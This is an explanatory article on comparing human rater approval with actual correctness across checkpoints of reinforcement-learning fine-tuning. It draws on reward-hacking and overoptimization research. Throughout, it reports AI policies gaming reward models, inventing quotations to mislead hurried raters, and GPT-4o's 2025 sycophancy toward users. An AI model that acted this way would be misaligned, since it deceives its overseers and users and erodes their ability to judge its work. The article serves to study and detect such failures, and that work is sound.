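# Tracking rater approval and correctness across checkpoints during reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

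## What is tracked during training, and why it takes two curves

Evaluators track rater approval and correctness by testing checkpoints, which are copies of a language model saved at successive points in its training. For each checkpoint, they measure how often people judge its outputs correct and how often the outputs actually are correct. People make mistakes, so the two figures rarely match, even at the start. A run is worrying if approval rises but correctness does not, because training is then teaching the model to look right without making it right more often.

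The method applies to reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, a late stage in training most current models. By then, the model has been trained to predict the text in an enormous body of writing and, usually, to imitate examples of good answers. During reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

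### How a run works

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) built a task in which a model answers questions about long stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, the model picks one of two possible answers and writes an argument for it.

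A round of training starts with a prompt, here a question with its two answers. The model responds, the response gets a score, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less. This cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same cycle for ChatGPT. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule for producing outputs from prompts. Now and then the training program saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, which evaluators can question later as if training had stopped there. Developers already test checkpoints for other purposes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, covers tests of dangerous capabilities on checkpoints from various points in training.

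Everything depends on the score. Asking a person about each output would cost far too much, so developers need something automatic. Where answers are checkable, a program can run the code or compare the number; the name for this is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Elsewhere the usual instrument is a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people prefer. Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of a course on this stage of training, gives the standard recipe. Annotators (often other AI systems now) see two responses to one prompt and choose the better. The reward model assigns each response a number $r$, and its own training adjusts those numbers until they fit the choices under the rule

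$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that an annotator would choose A. For the story task Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. They trained one on human verdicts on answers and arguments of exactly this kind, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' replies.

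Developers also keep an eye on how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. The usual measure is KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Developers estimate the divergence by sampling. They draw a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ from the current policy $\pi$, divide its probability under $\pi$ by its probability under the starting model $\pi_0$, take the logarithm, and average over many responses. If the policy's responses are typically twenty times as likely under $\pi$ as under $\pi_0$, the divergence is about 3. It is zero when the two distributions "produce identical outputs", as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts it. Many recipes subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. Several recent recipes have dropped this penalty, including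 those for GLM-5 and the Kimi models (Lambert, *Lecture 10*). Developers can still log the divergence in such runs, but it measures only how far the policy has moved, which may be the same whether the policy has learned to read stories carefully or to bluff.

### Reward, approval and correctness

Training reward is the score that training maximizes. In the story task, it comes from the reward model and is available for every output without extra work.

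Rater approval is the share of a checkpoint's outputs that human raters judge correct under the conditions of the test. Wen and colleagues gave raters the passage, the question, the two answers and the model's argument, and three minutes to decide. At an ordinary reading speed, a rater can read perhaps a fifth of the passage in that time, so they have to rely on the argument. Approval therefore depends on the raters and their conditions as well as on the model. If the same raters had an hour each, the approval rate would probably change even with identical outputs.

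Correctness is the share of outputs that match the gold label, the best available judgment obtained independently of the raters under test. For QuALITY, three to five people with no time limit determined the right answer to each question. These labels can be wrong, but the policy's arguments cannot influence them because the readers chose them before the policy wrote anything.

Developers train against a reward model because they cannot afford raters at every step, and they evaluate with hurried raters because they cannot afford careful experts for every output. The invented figures below show three possible results of these substitutions. All three runs have the same training reward, and approval and correctness are percentages.

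| Step | Training reward (all runs) | Run A: approval | Run A: correctness | Run B: approval | Run B: correctness | Run C: approval | Run C: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 63 | 55 | 63 | 55 | 63 | 55 |
| 200 | 0.65 | 66 | 60 | 63 | 55 | 66 | 55 |
| 300 | 0.71 | 69 | 65 | 60 | 50 | 69 | 55 |
| 400 | 0.76 | 72 | 70 | 57 | 45 | 72 | 55 |

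Run A is what everyone hopes for. The policy gets better at the questions, and reward and approval rise because of it.

In Run B the policy has found something that the reward model overrates and people do not, perhaps arguments padded with irrelevant quotations. Reward keeps rising while approval and correctness both fall. This has long happened in crude forms, with outputs that no reader approves. Wen and colleagues mention a summarizing model that raised its score on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, by writing barely readable summaries. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model favors them.

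Run C requires a trick that works on both the reward model and people, such as an invented quotation from a page the rater has no time to find. By the last checkpoint, raters approve half of the wrong answers, up from three in ten at the start. Wen and colleagues explain that one might expect this because a reward model that learns from human judgments can pick up human weaknesses, so a policy that exploits the model may also exploit people. They also point out that Run C is harder than Run B because the policy gets feedback only from the reward model, so whatever it learns has to carry over to the raters.

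Both B and C show reward hacking, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines as improving a measured objective by exploiting its omissions or artifacts without improving the intended outcome. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat an AI judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias term and noise. They say hacking occurs when the average bias term rises over training while average true quality stays flat or falls. B and C both meet this stricter definition after step 100. It excludes a mixed case that is surely common, in which the policy improves and also learns to exploit the judge's bias. Neither definition depends on whether people notice the hacking.

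Anyone who relies on raters needs the correctness columns to tell Run A from Run C. More raters would only measure the same 72% more precisely. Fresh questions would not help either, because the policy in Run C has not memorized its training questions, and its arguments work just as well on new ones. Developers usually catch a run like B by reading a few outputs themselves, but this fails for Run C because its arguments can mislead developers too. Wen and colleagues say the same of themselves and their readers.

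A similar failure occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, that flattered users and validated their doubts and impulses. Training had included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but no deployment test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because the users had responded well. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. The parallel is loose because those users were reporting what they liked, not what they thought was correct. But OpenAI had no second measurement to compare with their favorable response.

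### Why before and after is not enough

Wen and colleagues measured the model only before and after reinforcement learning. Two measurements can show that approval and correctness moved differently, but not when they diverged, and they can mislead about what training did. The first and last rows of Run C suggest that 400 steps taught the policy a little about stories and a lot about persuasion. The rows between show that all the gain in correctness came in the first 100 steps and all the extra persuasiveness came later, so training past step 100 added nothing useful. In Run B, the first and last rows suggest that reinforcement learning only damaged the model, but an early checkpoint was better than the starting model.

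Reward hacking starts at very different times in different runs. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, against an AI judge with a known bias added, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. At each step they compared the biased score with the score without the bias. Two of the eight combinations of dataset and bias never produced hacking. In the other six, it began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It usually developed quickly, and in five of the six the rate of the exploiting behavior rose by at least 40% within the next 100 steps. The exception was a bias toward a rigid output format, where the estimated starting point ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the threshold. A before-and-after test would have given much the same result for a run that went wrong almost immediately as for one that was sound for more than 400 steps. The reference score also came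 from an AI judge and there were no human raters, so the experiment shows how quickly a policy can find a flaw in its reward, but not whether people would have been fooled.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) also found large differences between models. It used the true reward only for evaluation. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to exploit the training reward. After a preliminary supervised phase that primed them to exploit it, several models learned to do so within 100 steps. Two of these peaked at hacking rates of 80 to 90%, while Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs hack, which an evaluator with only two checkpoints cannot identify.

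The remedy is to test many checkpoints and keep everything else the same. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) is a clear example of this design, although it studies a different question, namely whether training makes a model more inclined to seek resources and influence as means to other ends. It tests 16 checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 on the same 76 tasks, with the same instructions and the same AI judge. Thirteen of the checkpoints come from the reinforcement-learning run, spaced 25 steps apart near the beginning and more than 300 apart at the end. Because the tasks and scoring are fixed, any change in the curve must come from the checkpoint or from chance.

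### What the two curves are good for

The two curves are most immediately useful for choosing which checkpoint to keep. The results by training stage in *Olmo 3* (2025) show how much that choice can depend on the measure. On AlpacaEval, a chat test scored by an AI judge, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 69.1 after supervised training and 78.6 after a round of preference tuning, then 74.2 and 69.1 in its two final versions. On MATH, which has checkable answers, the same four checkpoints scored 95.6, 95.9, 96.1 and 96.2. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, the team shipped the checkpoint with better mathematics, coding and reasoning scores rather than the ones that did best with the chat judges. These are different tests on different prompts, so the scores are not an approval curve and a correctness curve, but the developer faces the same kind of choice.

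A checkpoint picked this way will tend to score slightly too high, because the highest point on a noisy curve is high partly by luck. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), choosing the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark, instead of using one for all, added about half a point on average across 24 training variants. Measuring the checkpoint again on questions that weren't used to choose it removes the bias.

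A developer can also use the curves to decide when to stop training. Reward nearly always keeps rising, so it gives no reason to end a run. In Run C, an evaluator with correctness figures would know by step 200 or 300 that further training was only making answers more persuasive, not more correct.

If the run is worth saving, knowing when the curves separated narrows the search for a fault in the reward, because developers can compare outputs from just before and just after that point to see what changed. Wen and colleagues have some evidence that the reward is the right place to look. When they trained on the gold labels, correctness rose while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the wrong outputs misled raters far less often. On the story task, this reward did not encourage good explanations, and the policy's arguments often left raters unsure, so approval can also understate progress.

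The last use concerns the raters more than the model. An evaluator can have people judge the same checkpoints with three minutes, ten minutes or half an hour to spend on the story, and find out how much time they need before approval follows correctness again. The result gives some idea of how far to trust hurried judgments on similar tasks without gold labels, such as summarizing long reports. This extrapolation is weaker the more the new task differs from the labeled one.

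## The proxy-versus-gold reward curve and how far the analogy holds

In Run B of the previous section, training reward kept rising while approval and correctness fell. Researchers call this overoptimization, which means training against an imperfect reward past the point where true quality stops improving. Plots of it usually show two curves. The proxy reward, which training maximizes, rises steadily. The gold reward, a more trustworthy score of the same outputs, rises, levels off and then falls.

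In the early experiments with human judges, people's approval was the gold curve, and it fell. Treating rater approval as the proxy and correctness as the gold gives approval a different role, so the analogy with those experiments is imperfect.

### Curves drawn with human judges

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They used the standard method, with a reward model trained on hired labelers' comparisons and a KL penalty. To see how far they could optimize against the reward model, they trained a range of policies on an early version of it, each with a different KL penalty. Labelers compared the policies' summaries with ones the original posters had written.

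Light optimization against the reward model produced better summaries. With more optimization, labelers' preference for the summaries fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with people's choices. When ROUGE, the word-overlap measure, was optimized instead, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level, which suggests that a better proxy can be optimized further before quality declines.

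Each point on this curve is a separate policy, so the curve compares amounts of optimization and does not follow one run through time. The raters were also unusually well placed to judge the summaries, because they had a short post to check against, detailed instructions and regular feedback. They agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. When such raters' approval falls, the summaries have probably got worse. On a task where raters cannot check much, quality might fall without approval falling.

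*AlpacaFarm* (2023) comes closer to a training history. Crowdworkers compared models' answers to general instructions with those of a fixed reference model. As PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, ran for more iterations, the trained model's win rate rose and then fell. The win rate also rose and then fell as n increased in best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the model's weights.

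The fall disappeared when the researchers replaced people with a single GPT-4 prompt, both for labeling the reward model's training data and for judging the results. Best-of-1024 then looked much better than PPO, which contradicted the human judgments. The researchers suspect that inconsistent human labels produce a worse reward model. Crowdworkers disagreed with the majority far more often than GPT-4 did (an error of 0.35 versus 0.10), and overoptimization seemed to reappear when the researchers added random errors to simulated labels. An evaluator who tests the whole procedure with a consistent AI judge may therefore conclude that training can safely run much longer than it can.

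In 2022, developers compared snapshots of a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant from one training process. They had updated its reward model with comparisons of recent policies' outputs. Crowdworkers talked to two snapshots at once and chose the better reply at each turn. The developers used these choices to calculate Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. One point of reward is worth about 174 Elo points, so the developers could compare people's ratings with those the reward model predicted.

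The assistant improved over training, but by less than the reward model predicted. Much of the discrepancy came from a difference in prompts. During training, the reward model scored single replies at the end of conversations that other models had produced, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the snapshots under test. When the developers ran the reward model on the crowdworkers' conversations, the discrepancy shrank considerably. It made little difference whether they used the size of the reward model's scores or only which reply it ranked higher. The remaining discrepancy could reflect flaws in the reward model that the policy had learned to exploit, or Elo's reduction of all pairwise preferences to a single scale.

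When tracking checkpoints, it helps to score and rate the same outputs, because reward measured on training prompts and approval measured on test prompts can diverge for reasons unrelated to reward hacking.

The same project also tried a check that needed fewer resources. The developers split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against one model while scoring them with the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but then the score from the second model fell behind. This check exposes quirks of a particular reward model, but it is much less likely to expose the raters' own weaknesses, because both models learned from their judgments.

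### A reward model in place of people

Curves rated by people have few points because every point needs many judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted enough points to fit a formula. Human labels on that scale would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as the proxies. Within the experiment, the gold model's score is true quality by definition, and running the model gives that score for any output.

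The researchers applied both best-of-n and PPO, and measured the amount of optimization by

$$d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0)}.$$

Reward is plotted against the square root of KL divergence because, when a policy changes by a small amount, reward changes roughly in proportion to that amount, but KL divergence changes in proportion to the square of that amount. The curve therefore starts out close to a straight line. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n and equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 nats for best-of-1000 (nats are the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural).

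With the starting model's gold reward set to zero, these two formulas fitted the gold curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The coefficient $a$ determines how much gold reward the policy gains as it starts to move, and $b$ determines how fast further movement reduces that gain. Both depend on the method and the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the decline came later. In reinforcement learning, $a$ hardly changed with proxy size.

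Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results well up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it cannot describe the first few steps of a run. The researchers kept it because a version without this defect extrapolated substantially worse.

Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, so it did not exploit the proxy any faster. They also judged their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the fitted laws might no longer hold for models that could. Models have become far more capable since then, which is a reason to treat the laws as a description of 2022 experiments.

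### Where the peak lies

The location of the peak follows from setting the slope of each curve to zero. For best-of-n,

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = a - 2bd = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

(A caption in the paper gives $a/(2b)$ as the maximum score, but it is the position of the maximum.) For reinforcement learning,

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,d^*.$$

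Suppose that a reinforcement-learning run has the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$. The gold reward then peaks at about 1.8 when $d^* = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, which is a KL divergence of about 20.

| $d$ | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.2 | 5 | 1.52 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 9.0 | 80 | 1.10 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

The top of the curve is nearly flat. At a quarter of the peak's divergence, the policy already has 85% of the peak's gain, and this holds for any $a$ and $b$ in the reinforcement-learning formula. Stopping somewhat early therefore loses little of the gain. Checkpoints on either side of the peak also differ so little that the peak is hard to find with noisy human ratings.

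Predicting the peak from early checkpoints is harder still, because its location depends exponentially on $a/b$. If $b$ were estimated at 0.40 but were actually 0.44, a 10% difference, the predicted peak would be at a divergence of 20 when the true peak was at about 13. The forecast would be more than 50% too high.

Many developers also replace the reward model partway through training, using fresh comparisons of the policy's current outputs. Gao and colleagues extended their law to this case by assuming that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. With $k$ equal rounds, this adds $b \log k$ to the bracket and moves the peak to $k$ times its former distance. They did not test this prediction and expected it to fail for large $k$. Still, it suggests that a curve fitted under one reward model will badly misplace the peak of a run that uses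 several.

### Why noise alone produces no peak

Noise in the proxy reward opens a gap between the proxy and gold curves, but noise alone doesn't necessarily make the gold curve turn down.

Let the proxy score be $\hat X = X + Z$, where $X$ is the gold reward and $Z$ is independent noise with an average of zero. Outputs with very high proxy scores are usually good and also lucky. If $X$ and $Z$ both follow normal distributions and the average gold reward is zero, the expected gold reward of an output with proxy score $\hat x$ is

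$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \hat x \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, noise accounts for half of any increase in proxy score, on average. Outputs with a proxy score of 2 have an average gold reward of 1, and outputs with a proxy score of 4 have an average of 2. The gap between proxy score and gold reward doubles, but the gold reward still rises. More noise makes the slope shallower but never negative.

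Gao and colleagues saw their gold curves fall, so something else was going on. They put most of the blame on the proxy's behavior with unfamiliar outputs. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy learns that longer is better without limit. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, past the point where the length helps anyone. (Noise with a sufficiently different distribution could also cause a fall.)

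*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) provides direct evidence for the first explanation. In three PPO runs, the researchers sorted the policy's responses by whether they contained tokens that were very unlikely given the reward model's training data. They paired each response with one from the starting model and checked whether the proxy agreed with a gold model about which was better. The two models agreed on 72% to 76% of pairs when the policy's response had no such tokens and on 58% to 62% when it did, where guessing would give 50%. The share of responses containing these tokens grew during training.

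This also explains how inconsistent labels could matter in *AlpacaFarm* even though pure noise produces no peak. A reward model trained on labels with random errors makes systematic mistakes, which a policy can learn to exploit.

A rise followed by a fall is only one possible shape for the true reward curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, in which a proxy overstates every score by the same constant but does no harm in best-of-n selection because it still ranks outputs perfectly. The paper also cites an analysis of selection methods in which, depending on the conditions, true reward may improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The absence of a peak in a checkpoint curve is therefore not evidence that the evaluation is faulty.

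### The laws after 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods with no separate reward model. These direct alignment algorithms, the best known of which is Direct Preference Optimization, train the policy directly on a fixed set of human comparisons. The researchers trained models of three sizes on the Reddit summarization data, using three algorithms and seven strengths of KL constraint, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the starting model. Many runs were at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The largest model showed little or no decline under one of the three algorithms.

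Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, did about equally well. *RePO* (2025) reported an accurate fit for another direct method after replacing $d$ with the average reward margin between preferred and rejected answers. A curve with two adjustable coefficients will fit many humps, so these fits are weak evidence for any particular formula or horizontal axis, though they are good evidence that humps are common.

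None of this tells a developer how much optimization a given reward model can bear. Gao and colleagues had varied the amount of comparison data without finding a clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

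$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

The argument treats alignment as picking a good response from a large pool in which quality follows a normal distribution. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, so the best possible result is the best of those $2M$. The expected maximum of a normal sample grows only as the square root of the logarithm of its size. A KL budget of $K$ sets a similar limit, roughly the best of $e^K$ draws. The lower of the two limits determines the gain.

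The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the range in the experiments, adds only about 6 nats to $\log M$.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy could not distinguish between the two logarithmic forms. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better than $\log M$. The trend held when noise reversed about a third of the labels, which is encouraging for work with human comparisons.

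The theory sets an upper bound on the gain but doesn't predict how steeply quality falls beyond the useful budget. In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model. They leave human preferences and policy training to future work, so their rule does not yet provide a way to choose a stopping step for reinforcement learning.

A gold reward model is still the normal stand-in for human raters. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses one to judge its policies. Every 50 steps, it also records KL divergence and how often the proxy and gold models agree about pairs of the policy's current outputs. An evaluator with human raters could similarly check how often the reward model agrees with the raters on each checkpoint's outputs.

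*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* explains that so few researchers use people because human evaluation is expensive and cannot return scores quickly enough during training. The paper tried to create a realistic setting by having GPT-4o imitate human judges. Under ordinary PPO, the Elo score went from 1178 at the start to 1182 after 79 steps and 1164 after 158. The starting model won only 53% of its comparisons with the final one, though the paper calls the decline severe.

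### Approval sits between reward and correctness

The table sets out what each of the main experiments maximized and who judged the result.

| Experiment | What the method optimized | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reward model trained on people's choices | Labelers |
| *AlpacaFarm*, human version | Reward model trained on people's choices | Crowdworkers |
| Chat assistant, 2022 | Reward model trained on people's choices | Crowdworkers |
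| Gao and colleagues | Reward model trained on a gold model's choices | The gold model |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Fit to people's choices, with no separate reward model | GPT-4 |
| Aouad and colleagues | Reward model trained on a gold model's choices | The gold model |

Every judge in the last column expresses a preference, and none checks responses against an answer key. The curves therefore show the gap between reward and approval, whether the approval comes from a person or a model, but not the gap between approval and correctness that separates Run C from Run A. Gao and colleagues said the main limitation of their work was that their setting did not capture mismatches between labels and human intent, such as labelers choosing answers that only appear to be what they want.

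A gold label records whether an answer is correct, but a gold reward model is a larger model of what people prefer. One of Gao and colleagues' examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Of 30,000 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sentence about potholes and the damage they do to passing vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55. The gold score rose with more optimization, even though the riddle's usual answer is a sponge.

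One riddle is little evidence about averages, but reward models do have this kind of weakness. When the developers of the 2022 chat assistant tested their reward model on a question about how US presidential elections work, it scored a fluent answer with subtle errors much higher than an honest "I don't know". If raters share the weakness, a policy that exploits it will get higher scores from both the proxy and gold models and more approval from raters.

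Approval also differs from a proxy reward because training does not maximize it directly. It rises only if people also approve of the outputs that the reward model scores highly. In the human-rated experiments, approval rose for a while and then stopped rising, although the reward models had been trained on the same kinds of judgments. If approval keeps rising late in a run, that needs an explanation, and real improvement and better persuasion are both possible.

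The formulas do not suit a percentage either. Both laws send gold reward, which has no fixed floor, toward minus infinity as $d$ grows, but approval has to stay between 0 and 100%. Rafailov and colleagues' fit to win rates shows that a bounded measure can follow the law over a limited range, though not near the ends of the scale.

Changes in gold reward are also harder to see in the approval rate as it nears 100%. Suppose approval starts at 60%, and treat the gold reward in the invented run above as an addition to the log-odds of approval. Approval is then 87% at a quarter of the peak's divergence, 90% at the peak, and 82% at four times the peak's divergence, where the policy has lost nearly 40% of its gain in gold reward. An evaluator with a few hundred ratings per checkpoint could easily mistake the first part of that decline for chance.

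Last, KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing training methods. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, but the two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward. A policy can also move a long way in directions that affect neither reward, or change its behavior greatly with a small, targeted shift. A threshold of 20 nats from one project therefore doesn't carry over to another that uses a different algorithm.

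Within one run, divergence is still a sensible horizontal axis. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If that holds, a plot against training steps will have much the same shape as a plot against $d$. With a KL penalty, the shapes differ because divergence levels off as training continues. In their setup, the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early, although they thought this might depend on the settings.

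### What to expect from human approval

The safest prediction is that the gap between reward and approval will grow. It did so with human judges in both the summarization experiments and the chat assistant, and noise alone would be enough to cause it. The evaluator can infer little about hacking from the size of the gap unless both measures are on the same scale and come from the same outputs.

Better reward models and more comparisons will probably delay the point at which further training stops helping. There is systematic evidence for this from gold models, but the evidence from human raters is thin and rests mainly on the finding that their ratings peak early when ROUGE is the optimization target.

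Approval may also peak and fall, as it did for Reddit summaries and general instructions, where raters could often see what had gone wrong. It is not yet known whether approval peaks when raters cannot check the answer, as in Wen and colleagues' story task with its three-minute limit. There is reason to expect the peak to come late or not at all on such tasks, because the policy may be learning the errors that people miss.

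The order of events is just as uncertain. If a policy first learns the task and then learns to persuade, correctness should level off while approval is still climbing, as in Run C. None of the experiments in the table could have observed this, since none measured correctness separately from preference. Nor did any fit either formula to human judgments of correctness. An evaluator who wants an alarm or a stopping rule has to base it on measured approval and correctness, because the coefficients from gold-model experiments cannot determine when to stop.

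## Choosing tasks, gold labels, raters and checkpoints

Measured approval and correctness depend on how the evaluator sets up the test. If raters can easily check every output, approval will follow correctness whatever the policy has learned. If the gold labels are wrong too often, raters can seem to get worse at judging outputs when they haven't changed.

### Tasks

A suitable task has answers that the evaluator knows and that raters struggle to check in the time they have.

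Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, designed reading questions that people can answer with enough time but often miss in a hurry. Unhurried readers set the gold labels, and five other people per question had only 40 seconds to skim or search the passage and 5 more seconds to answer. About half of the questions went into a hard subset because most of the hurried readers got them wrong. An evaluator can choose items for any new task the same way, by keeping those that people get right with enough time and wrong in a hurry. Wen and colleagues cut the four answer options to two, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a policy that guesses is right half the time.

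Programming is hard to check for a different reason. Raters can read and run the whole program, but many faults appear only on inputs that they don't think to try. *APPS* is a set of 10,000 problems from coding websites, ranging from introductory exercises to competition problems. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) reports an average of 21.2 test cases per problem in the test set, and a program counts as correct if it passes all of its problem's tests. In a pilot by Wen and colleagues, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a policy can win approval by handling the simple cases.

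In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used grade-school word problems that most adults could solve in a few minutes, and made them hard to check by giving raters 45 seconds per solution. They prefer mathematics to story questions because the judge can see the whole problem, so the model's advantage comes from ability rather than access to a text. That is true of the small AI judges in their experiment, but adult raters are limited mostly by time. Difficult programming problems are a better model of people supervising work that is beyond their ability.

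| Task | Why raters struggle | Gold label | Correct by guessing | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, two options | No time to read the passage | Vote of unhurried readers | 50% | 3 minutes |
| Programming | Faults show only on untried inputs | Unit tests | Almost none | 10 minutes |
| School mathematics | No time to check every step | Answer key | Almost none | 45 seconds |

The task must also match the policy's ability. If the policy gets everything right, there are no wrong outputs for measuring the false-positive rate. Even in Kirchner and colleagues' 2024 experiment, about a third of the problems in each round had only right or only wrong solutions in 128 attempts. Today's leading models solve nearly all grade-school problems, so evaluators using one of them would need harder mathematics.

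### Gold labels

Even unhurried readers make mistakes and sometimes disagree about what a question means. Pang and colleagues discarded questions that had no majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable, keeping 6,737 of 7,620. They then gave 367 of the remaining questions to new readers, three per question. The majority of the new readers agreed with the gold label on 93.5% of these questions and on 89.1% of the hard ones. If each question has one right answer, at least one of the two groups was wrong whenever they disagreed, so their error rates add up to at least 6.5%. Misreadings shared by both groups would raise that total. An error rate of around 5% is therefore realistic for labels of this kind, and the rate is probably higher on the hard questions that suit this evaluation best.

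Proofs and essays can't be labeled until the policy has written them, so experts have to judge the outputs, and a persuasive policy may mislead the experts too. In *ProofVerifier* (2026), four undergraduates labeled 864 mathematical proofs, with two judging each proof and a third settling disagreements. The work took about 90 hours, or roughly three minutes per judgment, which is as little time as the hurried raters had for the story questions. A majority vote does not produce a gold label if the labelers work under the same conditions as the raters being tested.

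Unit tests mostly err by passing wrong programs, because no set of tests covers every input. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic scoring, cites a project that expanded the tests for HumanEval, a programming benchmark, 80-fold. Measured pass rates fell by as much as 19 to 29%. Extended tests can also fail correct programs. On another benchmark, MBPP, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests and failed the extended ones were actually wrong.

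Answer keys tend to err in the other direction, by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2". The same review cites an audit of four configurations of common mathematics checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

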